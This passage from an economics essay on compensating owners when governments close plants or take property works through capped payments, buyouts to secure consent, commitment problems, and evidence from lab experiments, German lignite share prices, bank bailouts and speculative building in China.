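Shavell supports an exemption because replacing the old equipment would waste money, a reason that hardly applies to a plant that has become an emergency. If the factory's smoke turned out to be doing $50 million of harm despite the old scrubber, a $6 million replacement that stopped most of that harm would be worth buying. Shavell also rejects the idea that the prospect of a necessary reform wrongly discourages people from entering a business.

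### Capping the payment

A cap on compensation can insure owners without encouraging them to build too much. The regulator can base the cap on the best level of investment, as in Miceli and Segerson's fixed payment for land.

In the worked example, the best investment is 64 million. Suppose the government promises to refund the cost of the plant up to that amount. Below the cap, the firm gets back every extra dollar if the plant closes, so it keeps building as it would with a full refund. Above the cap, another million doesn't increase the refund and has only a 0.8 chance of earning anything. It adds less than a million to expected revenue, so the firm stops at 64 million. Social surplus returns to 64 million, and the expected cost to taxpayers is 12.8 million, compared with 20 million without the cap.

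This payment is too small to correct fiscal illusion. Once the plant exists, closing it destroys the 160 million it would have earned, whatever it cost to build. A government that counted only its payments would close it to prevent 70 million of harm. If the government instead pays for lost revenue up to a cap of 160 million, it faces the whole loss and the firm still builds 64. The cautious owner with a fortune of 100 million also builds 64, whereas she built only 35 when she had no cover. The expected cost to taxpayers rises to 32 million.

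To set either cap, the regulator must know how revenue rises with investment and how likely a shutdown is. In the example, the best investment is 100 × (1 − *p*)², which is 81 if the chance of a shutdown is 0.1, 64 if it is 0.2, and 25 if it is 0.5. The firm probably knows more about its plant than the regulator does, and it has good reason to say that a shutdown is unlikely, because it makes more money under a higher cap. If the regulator believes the chance is 0.1 when it is really 0.5, and caps refunds at 81, the firm will invest 81 and social surplus will be 9 instead of 25.

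A cap that is too low does less damage to investment than one that is too high. If the chance of a shutdown is 0.2 and the regulator caps refunds at 50 million, the firm still invests 64 million, because it bears the risk on the last 14 million itself, though it is less well insured. In Ed Nosal's model, which Miceli and Segerson also review, each owner receives the average value of all the properties at risk, so nobody has to calculate the right investment. One owner among thousands can hardly raise the average by building more. But if the properties differ, some owners receive too much and others too little. And in an industry of three or four firms, each could raise the average considerably.

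Capping the payment also fails to restore the best investment if a larger plant is more likely to be shut down. In the earlier example, where the best investment was about 40 million, a refund capped at 40 million has the same effect as the fixed payment of 40 million. If the government instead covers lost revenue up to what a 40 million plant would earn, the firm invests about 58 million.

### Paying only for unjustified closures

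Miceli and Segerson have proposed a rule under which compensation depends on whether the government acted efficiently. The government pays in full if the public benefit of closing the plant is less than what the plant would be worth with the right level of investment, and pays nothing otherwise. In the worked example the threshold is 160 million, so a government that closes the plant to prevent 50 million of harm has to pay, but one that closes it to prevent 300 million does not.

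If firms build plants of the right size, the government will avoid unjustified closures because they would cost it more than it would gain. Firms then expect only justified closures, for which they receive no compensation, so they have no reason to build too much. Neither side gains by changing its choice as long as the other side also chooses well.

In an alternative version, the government pays any owner who invested the right amount and refuses any owner who built too much. Miceli and Segerson find this equally efficient and say that the two versions differ only in who bears the cost. That difference is important to owners who dislike risk, because the first version leaves a careful owner with the whole loss from a justified shutdown, while the second insures her against it.

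Miceli and Segerson prefer the first version because it fits American case law better. The Supreme Court ruled for the coal company in 1922, but in 1987 it upheld a very similar Pennsylvania law without requiring compensation. They draw on Fischel to explain the difference. In 1922 anthracite was far more valuable than the land above the mines. By the 1960s people had other fuels and were willing to pay much more for houses and pleasant surroundings, so a restriction whose costs had probably exceeded its benefits had become worthwhile.

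The rule would be hard for courts to apply. A judge would have to estimate both the value of an efficient plant and the harm that the closure prevented, and nobody will have seen that harm if the closure worked. An official who fears that a court will underestimate the danger may wait for stronger evidence before ordering a closure. With capped payments, the court does not have to decide whether the closure was justified, but taxpayers then also pay for justified closures.

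### When the owners at risk pay the tax

Miceli's finding that the compensation rule does not affect investment depends on how the government raises the money. In his model, the government pays owners in proportion to the assessed value of the property it takes, and funds these payments by taxing the assessed value of the remaining properties.

The worked example gives the same result if it meets Miceli's conditions. Suppose that many identical firms each have a 0.2 chance of closure, and the government pays for all lost revenue. For every plant that closes, four stay open, so a levy of 25 percent on the revenue of the surviving plants covers the bill. A firm that invests *k* then expects

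0.2 × 20√*k* + 0.8 × 0.75 × 20√*k* − *k* = 16√*k* − *k*.

A bigger plant brings a bigger compensation payment if it closes and a bigger levy if it survives. These two effects cancel out, so the firm expects the same return as it would with no compensation and no levy, and it invests 64.

The levy works as an insurance premium that rises with the amount insured, as it does for the warehouse on the flood plain. Miceli's finding is therefore compatible with Kaplow's objection to free relief, because firms in Miceli's model pay for the relief. If each surviving firm paid the same levy regardless of its size, or if the general taxpayer paid, every firm would go back to investing 100. Miceli notes that Fischel and Shapiro found a distortion because they assumed a tax that did not depend on what each owner had built.

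Miceli also assumes that the government picks properties at random, so what an owner builds doesn't affect his chance of losing the property. That may be reasonable for houses in the path of a road. If each plant's chance of closure is instead *k*/320, and the levy still depends only on revenue, each firm invests about 87, when the best investment is about 40. A larger plant is more likely to close, and when it does, the firm collects the payment and doesn't pay the levy. To prevent this, the levy would have to rise with the plant's danger as well as its revenue.

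## Paying to get a reform passed, and whether the promise is believed

A cap or a levy can stop a firm from building too much, but neither helps a government get a closure approved. Suppose the plant in the worked example would earn $160 million if it stayed open, and closing it would spare a million residents $300 of harm each. Society would gain $140 million on net from the closure, but the firm would bear the entire loss while each resident would gain only $300.

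If the closure needs a vote in the legislature, the firm therefore has far more reason to campaign than anyone else. If a $20 million campaign raised the chance of defeating the bill from 20 to 70 percent, it would save the firm $80 million on average, four times its cost. A resident who took a week off work to campaign for the bill would probably lose more than $300 in wages and would hardly change the odds.

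Now suppose the bill gives the firm $130 million if the plant closes. The closure would then cost it only $30 million, and the campaign would save it $15 million on average, which is less than the campaign costs. Any payment above $120 million makes the campaign not worth running, so the government can win the firm's consent without covering its whole loss.

Economists often approve of a reform if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2021), in *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups*, consider what happens if the government really pays. They define a "buyout" as a plan that fully compensates a group for accepting a reform it would otherwise block, with money borrowed against the reform's future savings. One of their examples is American tax filing. The tax authority already has the information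 to complete most people's returns, and letting it do so would save an estimated $2 billion a year. Tax preparation companies spend more than $30 million a year on lobbying and have so far prevented the change.

### Relief as the price of consent

Masur and Nash draw on Levmore to argue that Kaplow's case against relief can rest on a false choice. Kaplow compares the existing law with a reform that offers no relief, and finds the reform better. But if the losers can block that reform, the legislature has to choose between the existing law and a reform with relief. Relief is then worth granting as long as the reform is still an improvement after the cost of relief is included.

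Suppose in the example that each dollar raised in taxes costs society an extra 30 cents, because taxes discourage work and take effort to collect. Paying the firm $130 million then costs society $39 million and reduces the gain from the closure from $140 million to $101 million. The payment is still worthwhile because it raises the bill's chance of passing from 30 percent, when the firm campaigns against it, to 80 percent. Society's average gain rises from $22 million, after subtracting the cost of the campaign, to about $81 million.

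Michael Trebilcock, a law professor at the University of Toronto, makes a broader case for relief in *Dealing with Losers* (2014). In an extract in the magazine *Policy Options*, he describes how Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 gave plantation owners £20 million, almost 40 percent of the government's budget at the time. It immediately freed only children under six and made everyone else an "apprentice", to be released in 1838 or 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because they thought the bill would otherwise fail, especially in the House of Lords, where plantation owners had many allies.

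The Act is a strong example of a bargain that people thought necessary, though nobody can know what the Lords would have done without the money. It also shows that buying consent can burden the people a reform is meant to help, since the owners received several more years of labour from the enslaved people as well as cash. Many of Trebilcock's modern examples likewise involve exemptions or delays, such as gun laws that exempt existing gun owners and vehicle standards that apply only to new models. These can win votes without adding to the budget, but they are of little use in an emergency.

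Governments sometimes defeat organised opponents without paying them. Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high to benefit landowners, without adopting proposals to compensate them, though Arel-Bundock and Pelc think compensation might have brought repeal sooner. In *The political economy of policy transitions*, Trebilcock argues that concentrated interests cannot always protect themselves, citing the growth of environmental and safety regulation since the 1980s, often against their wishes. He also criticises economists who expect politicians to adopt a reform as soon as someone has demonstrated its benefits. He thinks reform usually needs political leaders who combine relief for the losers with an appeal to the public's values.

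### What the payment encourages later

Kaplow accepts that compensation can weaken opposition to good reforms, such as opening the taxi trade to drivers without expensive licences. But he asks why it would not also weaken opposition to bad ones. If the winners had to compensate every loser in full, they would gain only from reforms whose benefits exceed their costs. In practice, compensation may go only to losers with political influence. For example, a reform might bring its supporters $200 million but cost one powerful company $120 million and thousands of scattered customers $150 million. The supporters could compensate the company and still gain $80 million, so the reform may pass even though society would lose $70 million.

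The powerful may also ask for something more damaging than money. Masur and Nash cite American clean air law, where polluting plants in eastern states obtained an amendment that made it harder for western states, which had cleaner air, to use looser pollution rules to attract competitors. They add that firms that have won relief once have a reason to lobby for its extension. Masur and Nash would therefore often let the legislature decide whether to grant relief, and have an independent agency choose its form and divide it among the claimants.

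Kaplow's other objection is that an industry will lobby harder for a special privilege if it expects compensation when the privilege ends. Canadian milk quotas illustrate the problem. The government originally gave farmers free quotas, each a right to sell a set quantity of milk, and the farmers could later sell them. Waverman, an economist who reviewed *Dealing with Losers* for Energy Regulation Quarterly, reports that the quota for one cow's milk was worth about $28,000 in 2009. Abolishing the system would hurt farmers who had recently paid that price and the banks that had lent them the money. The country's 12,000 dairy farms gave their association $75 million a year, much of which could be spent defending the quotas.

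Trebilcock would phase out the quotas over ten years and compensate the farmers who had bought them more recently. Those who had held quotas since the 1970s, about half of all dairy farmers, would get no compensation because they had already enjoyed decades of extra profit. Taxes on dairy products and on exports would cover the cost. This would be much cheaper than paying everyone, but the excluded farmers would still have a reason to fight the reform. Waverman concludes that governments should think carefully before creating a privilege they may later have to buy back.

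An industry's gain from more secure privileges may be smaller than it appears. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *Legal Durability*, points out that a duty to compensate makes an existing policy more expensive to change and so likely to last longer. But rivals have more reason to contest a longer-lasting privilege, so the industry may have to spend more to obtain it. In some versions of his model, this extra spending cancels out the industry's gain from durability, and the contest uses up more resources.

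A buyout can also encourage other groups to block reforms in the hope of a payment. This form of moral hazard differs from building a larger plant because holding out for money requires no investment. Arel-Bundock and Pelc tested how much such concerns affect Americans' support for buying out the coal industry, buying out tax preparation companies, and offering dictators amnesty to end civil wars. Majorities supported all three, though only the coal buyout had a clear majority. Reminding people about moral hazard made them warier of the coal buyout but did not change their views of the other two.

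People were more willing to compensate workers than companies, and they judged buyouts mostly as a way of redistributing money. This is a problem for a government that needs a company's consent, because the payment most likely to secure it may be the one voters like least. Supporting a buyout in a survey also costs respondents nothing, and support may fall once they have to pay for it through taxes.

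### Promises and expectations

Even a government that has chosen the best policy in advance may want to abandon it later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, and people would stay away if they were sure the government would never build dams and levees to protect them. But they know that once enough houses stand on the plain, protecting those houses will be the government's best choice, so they build there and the government then builds the dams and levees.

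The government in this example makes the best decision for the future each time it acts, but it mistakenly treats the houses as given, when people built them because they could predict its decision. A government that vows never to pay for a plant's closure has the same problem. If a large industry faces ruin, and thousands of workers and several banks depend on it, the government may decide that paying is now the lesser evil. Kydland and Prescott note that people build the houses only if no law prohibits it. A government that cannot convince people that it will refuse to pay may therefore do better to limit construction directly.

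A promise to pay creates the opposite temptation, to withhold the money once the promise has had its effect. Kydland and Prescott's second example is the patent, which rewards inventors by letting them keep competitors out of the market for a time. Once an invention exists, society would do best to let everyone copy it immediately, but many inventors would not do the work if they expected that. Similarly, a government that has promised $160 million for closing a plant can save public money by breaking its promise once the plant has closed. By then the firm has lost its best bargaining position because it can no longer stop the closure, and its workers may have moved on to other jobs and causes.

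The firm can foresee this when it decides whether to campaign. In the example, it accepts the closure only if its expected compensation is at least $120 million. It will therefore reject even a promise to cover the full $160 million if it thinks the chance of being paid is below 75 percent.

In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu sees this as a general obstacle to efficient political bargains. A private seller can sue a buyer who doesn't pay, but people who hold political power cannot bind themselves to an agreement, because no outside body is strong enough to enforce it. Commitment also mattered in a laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem*, where outcomes were generally better when participants had more opportunities to bind themselves.

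How much firms invest depends on the compensation they expect, which may differ from what the law promises. In the worked example, the firm invests 64 million if it expects no compensation and 100 million if it expects full payment for lost revenue. Suppose one government vows never to pay, another promises to pay in full, and firms think each is as likely to break its word as to keep it. Under either government, firms see an even chance of full payment or none, so they invest 81 million in both cases.

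A surprise payment comes too late to affect existing plants, but it can affect later ones. Suppose firms expect no compensation, and the government then closes a plant and compensates its owner. If this makes the next firms to build think there is an even chance of payment, they will invest 81 million.

In Kaplow's example from taxation, a government could seize everyone's capital once without discouraging future saving if people believed its promise never to do it again. They probably wouldn't, and the resulting loss of investment could cost more than the seizure raised. Defaulting on compensation would damage trust in the same way. The government would save money on one closure, but the owners of the next dangerous plant would have less reason to cooperate.

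Governments can make their promises more reliable through constitutional rules, laws in which a legislature binds an agency, and strong public norms against arbitrary confiscation, all of which Kaplow mentions. A government can also sign a contract that makes it liable for damages if it breaks its promise. An ordinary statute is weaker, because US courts presume that it states a policy that a later legislature may change. Stronger commitments have a drawback, since a government can use them to protect its policies after voters have rejected them. A refusal to compensate is harder to make binding than a promise, because a later legislature can usually vote to pay anyway.

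### When a promise does more good than harm

A simple condition shows when an easier shutdown is worth the extra danger that a promise may create. Let *π* be the chance that a danger requiring a shutdown arises, and let *q* be the chance that the shutdown is then carried out. *H* is the harm if it is not, *C* is the payment to the owners, and *λ* is the cost to society of raising each dollar of public money, beyond the dollar itself. A subscript 0 means that there is no promise, and a subscript 1 means that there is one. The promise helps if

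*π*₀(1 − *q*₀)*H* > *π*₁(1 − *q*₁)*H* + *λπ*₁*q*₁*C*.

The left side is the expected harm without a promise. The right side is the expected harm with one, plus the expected cost of funding the payment. As in Michelman's calculation, the payment itself doesn't count, because it is only a transfer.

To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose that without a promise the danger has a 10 percent chance of arising and the government has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, so *π*₀ = 0.10 and *q*₀ = 0.5. The expected harm is then 0.05*H*. If a promise raises the chance of a shutdown to *q*₁ = 0.7, the expected harm becomes 0.3*π*₁*H*. Leaving funding costs aside, the promise helps only if *π*₁ stays below 0.05/0.3, or about 0.167, which is two-thirds higher than *π*₀.

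Suppose that extra investment raises *π*₁ to 0.12 and that *λ* is 0.3. The expected harm is then 0.036*H*, and funding the payment costs 0.0252*C* on average. The promise reduces expected harm by 0.014*H*, so it is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 1.8 times *C*. With a payment of $100 million, the promise easily passes this test if an unstopped danger would do $1 billion of harm, but fails if it would do only $150 million.

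The result can change a lot with small changes in the two probabilities. The table keeps the same starting point and funding cost.

| Chance of danger with the promise (*π*₁) | Chance of a shutdown with the promise (*q*₁) | Harm needed for the promise to help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.7 | More than 1.05 times the payment |
| 0.12 | 0.7 | More than 1.8 times the payment |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | More than 6.3 times the payment |
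| 0.17 | 0.7 | The promise never helps |
| 0.12 | 0.6 | More than 10.8 times the payment |
| 0.12 | 0.9 | More than 0.85 times the payment |

A promise could even make a shutdown less likely if the government cannot find the money. Kaplow cites a 1979 study by Cordes and Weisbrod, who found that US federal highway funding tended to shift towards states with lower compensation requirements. In that case, having to pay seems to have discouraged governments more than it reduced opposition. With the invented numbers, a promise that failed to raise *q* above 0.5 would be harmful no matter how large *H* was.

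The condition also leaves out the value of the plants that close. The promise raises the probability that the government shuts down a plant from 0.05 to 0.12 × 0.7, or 0.084. If each closure destroys something worth *C*, this adds 0.034*C* to the cost, and *H* has to exceed about 4.2*C* instead of 1.8*C*. The harm may also grow, because firms that expect payment build larger plants. If the promise made the harm about 39 percent larger, it would do more harm than good even if funding cost nothing and the lost plants were worthless.

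Some firms may already count on a rescue, however, and a promise to them should be compared with that expectation. They may have built so much that the chance of danger is 0.12 even without a promise. A formal promise would then add less to investment, but it could still reassure owners enough to stop them fighting the shutdown. If it raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.7, it would reduce the expected harm as long as the chance of danger stayed below 0.2.

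The promise's credibility also matters at two different times. Firms decide how much to build when they first hear the promise, but they decide whether to resist when the shutdown arrives, perhaps under another government with less money. If they believed the promise when they built but have since come to doubt it, the public faces a larger danger from the extra building, and the shutdown is no easier to carry out.

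## Laboratory, share-price and bank evidence on expected payment

The case against compensation assumes that investors notice a payment they may receive years later and invest more because of it. Economists have tested parts of this assumption using an investment game played by students, the share prices of German power companies and the records of German banks.

### Breach of contract in the laboratory

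Contract law has much the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a manufacturer builds a machine that works only with one supplier's parts. If the supplier gets a better offer and backs out before delivery, the machine is useless. A manufacturer who would receive damages is like a plant owner who expects compensation for a closure. The supplier may be right to back out, since the parts may be worth more to the other customer. The manufacturer should therefore spend less on the machine when a better offer is likely.

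Three common measures of damages match forms of compensation in the worked example. Liquidated damages are a sum fixed in the contract, expectation damages cover the profit the buyer would have made, and reliance damages refund what the buyer spent. *An experimental comparison of reliance levels under alternative breach remedies* (Sloof, Leuven and colleagues, 2003) tested all three. Subjects did not overinvest when the payment was a fixed sum, but they did when it covered lost profit. Refunds gave them a further reason to invest, because investing more made it more expensive for the seller to break the contract, and subjects responded to that incentive too.

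Buyers and sellers in that experiment could not renegotiate after a breach. Sloof, Oosterbeek and colleagues (2001) allowed renegotiation in a companion experiment with 200 students in Amsterdam, reported in *Breach remedies, reliance and renegotiation*. In each round, a buyer chose an investment *I* between 0 and 100. This cost *I*² points and added 100*I* points to what the pair could earn by trading. A wheel of fortune then decided whether the seller received an outside offer worth 7,000 points. The chance was one in five in half of the rounds and three in five in the rest. The students saw neutral labels, colours and points, with no mention of buyers, sellers or investments.

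If the chance of an outside offer is *p*, one more unit of investment adds 100(1 − *p*) points on average and costs about 2*I* points. The pair's total earnings are highest when *I* = 50(1 − *p*), which is 40 when *p* is 0.2 and 20 when *p* is 0.6. A buyer who is fully compensated for lost profit gains the 100 points whether or not the seller leaves, so she should invest 50 in both cases. The table compares these predictions with the average choices.

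| Payment if the seller leaves | Predicted, 1-in-5 chance | Actual, 1-in-5 chance | Predicted, 3-in-5 chance | Actual, 3-in-5 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 40 | 47 | 20 | 32 |
| Lost profit | 50 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
| Refund of the investment | 50 | 58 | 85 or 90 | 69 |

With compensation for lost profit, the students invested almost as much when an outside offer was three times as likely, even though the best investment was then half as large. This was wasteful because, at the higher chance of an offer, raising the investment from 20 to 50 costs 2,100 points but adds only 1,200 to the pair's expected earnings.

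Under the fixed sum, buyers did pay attention to the odds. They still invested too much, though at the higher chance their average investment fell to 26 in the last decision. Part of the excess may come from the bargaining, because buyers under this rule who renegotiated after a mistaken breach kept about 80 percent of the return on each extra unit, not the half that the theory predicted.

Refunds led to the most investment. A buyer who would only get her money back wanted the seller to stay, and any investment above 60 made their trade worth more than the outside offer. When the chance of an outside offer was higher, investment averaged 75 in the last decision. Landowners who overbuild to divert a road have the same motive, and a firm might try to make its plant too valuable to close.

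Sloof and colleagues also tested a rule under which the seller could leave only with the buyer's consent. The rule resembles a reform that a firm can block until someone pays it. Theory predicted investments of 45 and 35, because a larger investment leaves less to gain from letting the seller go, and the buyer shares that gain. The students invested more, 50 and 47. The experimenters suspect that buyers saw that a larger investment strengthened their bargaining position but overlooked that it left less to bargain over.

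The experiment did not test a close equivalent of closure without compensation. When the students had no contract, they invested 29 and 22, but the seller could then demand part of the return even if he stayed, which discouraged investment for a different reason. The students also knew the exact odds, played for about $20 and took the damages from another student in the session. In the earlier experiment, fairness and a wish to return favours somewhat weakened the motives to overinvest, so people may show less restraint when the money comes from millions of taxpayers.

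Few experiments have studied investment under the threat of a government taking. Serra Garcia's thesis chapter "The Threat of Expropriation" is part of a study of moral hazard in credit markets. In *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain*, DeSantis, McCarter and Winn (2018) tested two taxes as ways to bring separately owned plots together without compulsory purchase. Their experiment concerns how owners sell their land, whereas the theory of overinvestment concerns what they build on it beforehand.

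### Share prices and the German coal levy

In March 2015, Germany's economy ministry proposed a "climate levy" on power stations more than twenty years old. Owners would pay up to €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted above an annual allowance. The levy would fall almost entirely on lignite, a brown coal that produces more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than other fuels. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2019) estimated that the levy would apply to 41 percent of the lignite capacity of RWE, a large power company, and could cut the company's profits by 18 percent.

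Industry and unions protested, and in July the governing coalition replaced the levy with a "security reserve". It would pay owners €1.61 billion to take about an eighth of the country's lignite capacity off the market, keep it on standby and later close it. Sen and von Schickfus calculated that this would leave RWE's profits slightly higher than before. The German parliament's research service then concluded that the payments might break European Union state aid rules. The press reported this in August, and in September the European Commission said it was considering a formal procedure.

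Sen and von Schickfus used an event study to find out what investors had expected at each stage. The method estimates how a company's shares would have moved without the news. From earlier trading, the researcher calculates how closely the shares usually follow the market:

normal return = *a* + *b* × market return.

The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal one. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2, so the shares usually rise by 1.2 percent when the market rises by 1 percent. If the market rises by 1 percent on the day of the news and the shares fall by 3 percent, the abnormal return is −4.2 percent. Sen and von Schickfus estimated *a* and *b* over 90 trading days and added up the abnormal returns for the five days around each announcement.

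A single announcement cannot show whether investors expect compensation. Share prices react only to the part of the news that investors did not expect, so a flat price after the levy proposal could mean that investors ignored the risk, had already marked the shares down, or expected the government to pay. The later announcements help distinguish these explanations, because each explanation implies a different sequence of price movements.

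| What investors believed beforehand | Levy proposed | Payment offered | Payment in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignored the risk altogether | No change | No change | No change |
| They expected neither a loss nor a payment | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| They expected a loss but no payment | No change | Rise | Fall |
| They expected a loss and a payment | No change | No change | Fall |

The results fit the last row. RWE's average abnormal return was 1.2 percent around the levy announcements and −0.7 percent around the announcements of payment, both too small to distinguish from zero. The return fell to −10.2 percent when the payment came into doubt, with a standard error of 1.9 points. E.ON, another power company with lignite plants, showed the same pattern, with returns of 1.1, −1.9 and −7.2 percent.

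The flat share-price response to the levy is informative because the news seems to have surprised investors. The ministry had not even told its coalition partner, and trading in electricity futures jumped when the news came out. Electricity traders apparently took the proposal seriously, but shareholders did not expect it to cost them money.

However, investors who expected the industry to defeat the levy would also have ignored it, and would have sold their shares when the state aid dispute made the levy more likely to return. The size of the fall suggests that they did fear its return. Sen and von Schickfus estimate that RWE lost around €2 billion in market value, more than the reserve would have paid to all the plants together. The share prices are therefore stronger evidence that investors expected some kind of protection than that they expected cash.

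RWE had published disappointing results the day before the August report, and adjusting for them removes much of the 13.5 percent fall in its share price. The main evidence therefore comes from September, when RWE's shares fell by 15 percent and E.ON's by 22 percent. E.ON's larger fall is strange, because old lignite plants made up only 8 percent of its generating capacity, compared with 31 percent of RWE's.

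E.ON's greater reliance on nuclear power could explain its larger fall, because the press reported that same week on a government study finding that power companies had set aside too little money to dismantle their reactors. Sen and von Schickfus checked this explanation against EnBW, a third company with many reactors but no lignite plants old enough for the levy. EnBW's shares did not move significantly, which is evidence against the nuclear explanation but leaves E.ON's larger fall unexplained.

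Sen and von Schickfus call compensation "almost a self-fulfilling prophecy", because refusing to pay does more damage when investors have counted on being paid. Similarly, in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, the houses built on the plain make the dams worth building. Sen and von Schickfus recommend that governments commit early and credibly to the climate policy and to whether they will pay compensation.

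### Banks that expect a rescue

Bank records can show whether people take more risk when they expect help, but comparing rescued banks with other banks is not enough, because a rescued bank was already in trouble and may have been either reckless or unlucky. In a presentation of their research, Dam and Koetter explain that a bank first chooses how much risk to take, given its chance of being rescued. If it then gets into distress, the regulator either bails it out or lets it leave the market.

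Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used regional politics to isolate the effect of an expected rescue, assuming that politics changed a bank's chance of a bailout but did not directly change its risk. Their sample covered all observed injections of rescue capital and all exits of distressed banks in Germany from 1995 to 2006. They estimated that raising bailout expectations by two standard deviations would increase the probability of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

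An earlier version of the paper gives the marginal effect as 7.2 basis points (0.072 percentage points). If this is the extra risk of distress for each percentage point added to the chance of a bailout, the expected chance of rescue would have to rise by nearly 40 points, a large change, to raise the risk of distress from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

The estimate also depends on regional politics affecting risk only through bailout expectations. This assumption is weakest for savings banks, because municipalities own them and local politicians often sit on their supervisory boards. Politicians who are willing to rescue a bank might also press it to lend to weak local firms. Savings banks would then be riskier where bailouts were more likely, even if their managers never thought about being rescued.

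In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) used data from 1996 to 2006 to compare the behaviour of Germany's savings banks before and after they lost their government guarantees in 2001, following a lawsuit. In a working paper version, they concluded that the savings banks took less risk as a result, and they noted that bond yields in a comparison group had not changed. This agrees with Dam and Koetter's finding and does not rely on regional politics to predict rescues.

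The effect may be weaker outside banking. Hett and Schmidt studied how closely the value of a company's debt followed its share price. Lenders normally lose when a company weakens, but if they expect a rescue, their bonds hold their value even as the shares fall. After the rescue of the American investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, the link between debt and shares weakened at financial companies. It almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed, especially among investment banks and other large institutions. Hett and Schmidt found no comparable effect among non-financial companies. Their lenders may not have expected the government to help, so the result does not show how a non-financial company would behave if it were promised payment.

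The proportional rise in Dam and Koetter's estimate, about 42 percent, gives a sense of scale for the earlier trade-off between a safer build-out and an easier shutdown. A promise might raise the chance that a necessary shutdown happens from 50 to 70 percent, but also raise the chance of danger by 42 percent, from 10 to about 14 percent. With the same funding cost as before, that promise would help only if the harm from an unstopped danger was more than about four times the payment. Industrial firms could respond more or less strongly than banks.

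A bank bailout also differs from payment for a closed plant because the bank usually keeps operating and the rescue protects its depositors as well as its owners. Protected depositors have less reason to withdraw from a risky bank, so it can keep borrowing cheaply even if its owners expect to lose their stake. The Amsterdam experiments separate the investor's own incentive from such effects, though only with students and small sums. The German share prices come from investors with money at stake in an actual closure policy, but they reflect what those investors expected the government to do, not whether RWE had built more plants because it expected compensation.

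## Field evidence from land and power plants

On the edges of Chinese cities, some property owners build in order to collect compensation. When a local government is about to clear a village for development, they add rooms, floors or sheds that they expect to be demolished soon afterwards.

### Building in order to be paid

In November 2009, the Chinese government approved a Disney theme park in Shanghai's Pudong district. Within a week, as Shanghai Daily reported, several empty storehouses stood around a fertilizer shop in Zhaohang Village, and landowners and contractors were covering bare land with rows of prefabricated sheds. Some villagers told state television that they thought land with buildings on it could bring about ten times as much compensation as bare land, though officials had not yet announced any terms.

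In Guiyang, homeowners next to a development site extended their houses under blue metal roofs. According to Justin Jin's *Chinese residents build make-shift blue tin roofs to get better compensation*, compensation there depended partly on a house's habitable area.

In the land model of 1984, full compensation equals the market value of the property, so nobody gains by putting up a useless shed. But a formula based on floor area can pay more for a building than it cost to build. Suppose a shed costs 100 yuan per square metre, has no other use, and adds 500 yuan per square metre to the payment. The owner profits on average if the chance of demolition is above one in five. Once the government approves the project, demolition is almost certain, and the owner can expect to make nearly 400 yuan per square metre. Society gets nothing for the 100 yuan spent, whereas the extra investment in the dangerous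 plant earned back most of its cost.

These reports show that people built and what they hoped to receive, but not how much they would have built anyway. Liu's *Bargaining for home* cites research by Xinhong Zhou, who found that most residents of "urban villages", old farming settlements surrounded by a growing city, added floors to their houses to earn rent. Rent is a poor explanation, though, for empty sheds that appear within a week of a project's approval. A researcher could separate the rent motive from the compensation motive by comparing similar villages with and without a demolition plan, or the same villages before and after a change in the payment formula.

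A government can remove the reward for extra floor area by paying every household the same. Caixin Global's *The Violence Behind Shantytown Redevelopment* (2019) describes such a plan in the city of Luohe, where from 2013 the authorities offered each household a new 200-square-metre home and between 300,000 and 400,000 yuan in cash. By 2016, only a third of households in one village had signed. Many villagers said that as more people came to see the offer as a bad deal and refused to sign, demolitions began before owners had agreed terms. Caixin Global does not blame the refusals on the flat payment, but the owner of a large house has a reason to object to one. Payment per household also gives a family a reason to divide into two households on paper.

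Fixed payments that are too low can lead people to invest too little. *Land Acquisition for Industrialization and Compensation of Displaced Farmers* (Ghatak and Mookherjee, 2011) models tenants who farm land that their landlord may sell for a factory. The law gives each evicted tenant a fixed sum, because outsiders cannot verify how much he has improved his plot. The landlord sells if the price exceeds this sum plus his own share of the harvest.

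Suppose a plot yields a harvest worth 100, which the landlord and tenant share equally. A landlord who owes the tenant no compensation will sell for anything above 50, even though the land is worth 100 as a farm. The landlord ignores the tenant's loss, much as a government with fiscal illusion ignores losses it doesn't have to compensate. Tenants who foresee a sale put less work into the soil. If the landlord must pay the tenant 50, he will sell only for more than 100. Ghatak and Mookherjee find that in many circumstances it is efficient to pay tenants even more than they lose. Landlord and tenant each receive only part of the return on their own investment, so they still invest too little. A somewhat higher payment encourages both to invest more because it makes a sale less likely.

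### Cut-off dates

The usual response to speculative building is to set a cut-off date, after which new investment earns no right to compensation. The World Bank requires one in its resettlement rules for the projects it finances. The borrowing government counts the people and property in the project area, sets a cut-off date linked to that census, and publicises the date locally. If it has publicised the date clearly, it does not have to compensate people who move in afterwards.

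Like a cap on compensation, a cut-off date insures existing owners without rewarding extra building, because anything built after the date adds nothing to the payment.

The cut-off date works only if it comes before people learn of the project. If a minister announces a railway in January and the surveyors begin counting in June, owners along the route have five months to build, and the Shanghai sheds took a week to put up. The government can begin the census before the announcement, or backdate the cut-off to the announcement and use aerial photographs to show what was standing then. Even if the government keeps the route secret, officials and their friends hear of it first and can buy or build along it.

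Delay after the date also causes problems. If the railway stalls for ten years, families may get no compensation for roofs they repair or fruit trees they plant in the meantime, so they let their property decay. Setting a new date would be fairer to them, but it would also reward anyone who had built sheds hoping the date would change.

A cut-off date cannot undo what owners built before it in the expectation of compensation. The government must then either pay for that investment or refuse to pay owners who may not have speculated.

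### Cutting trees before the rule arrives

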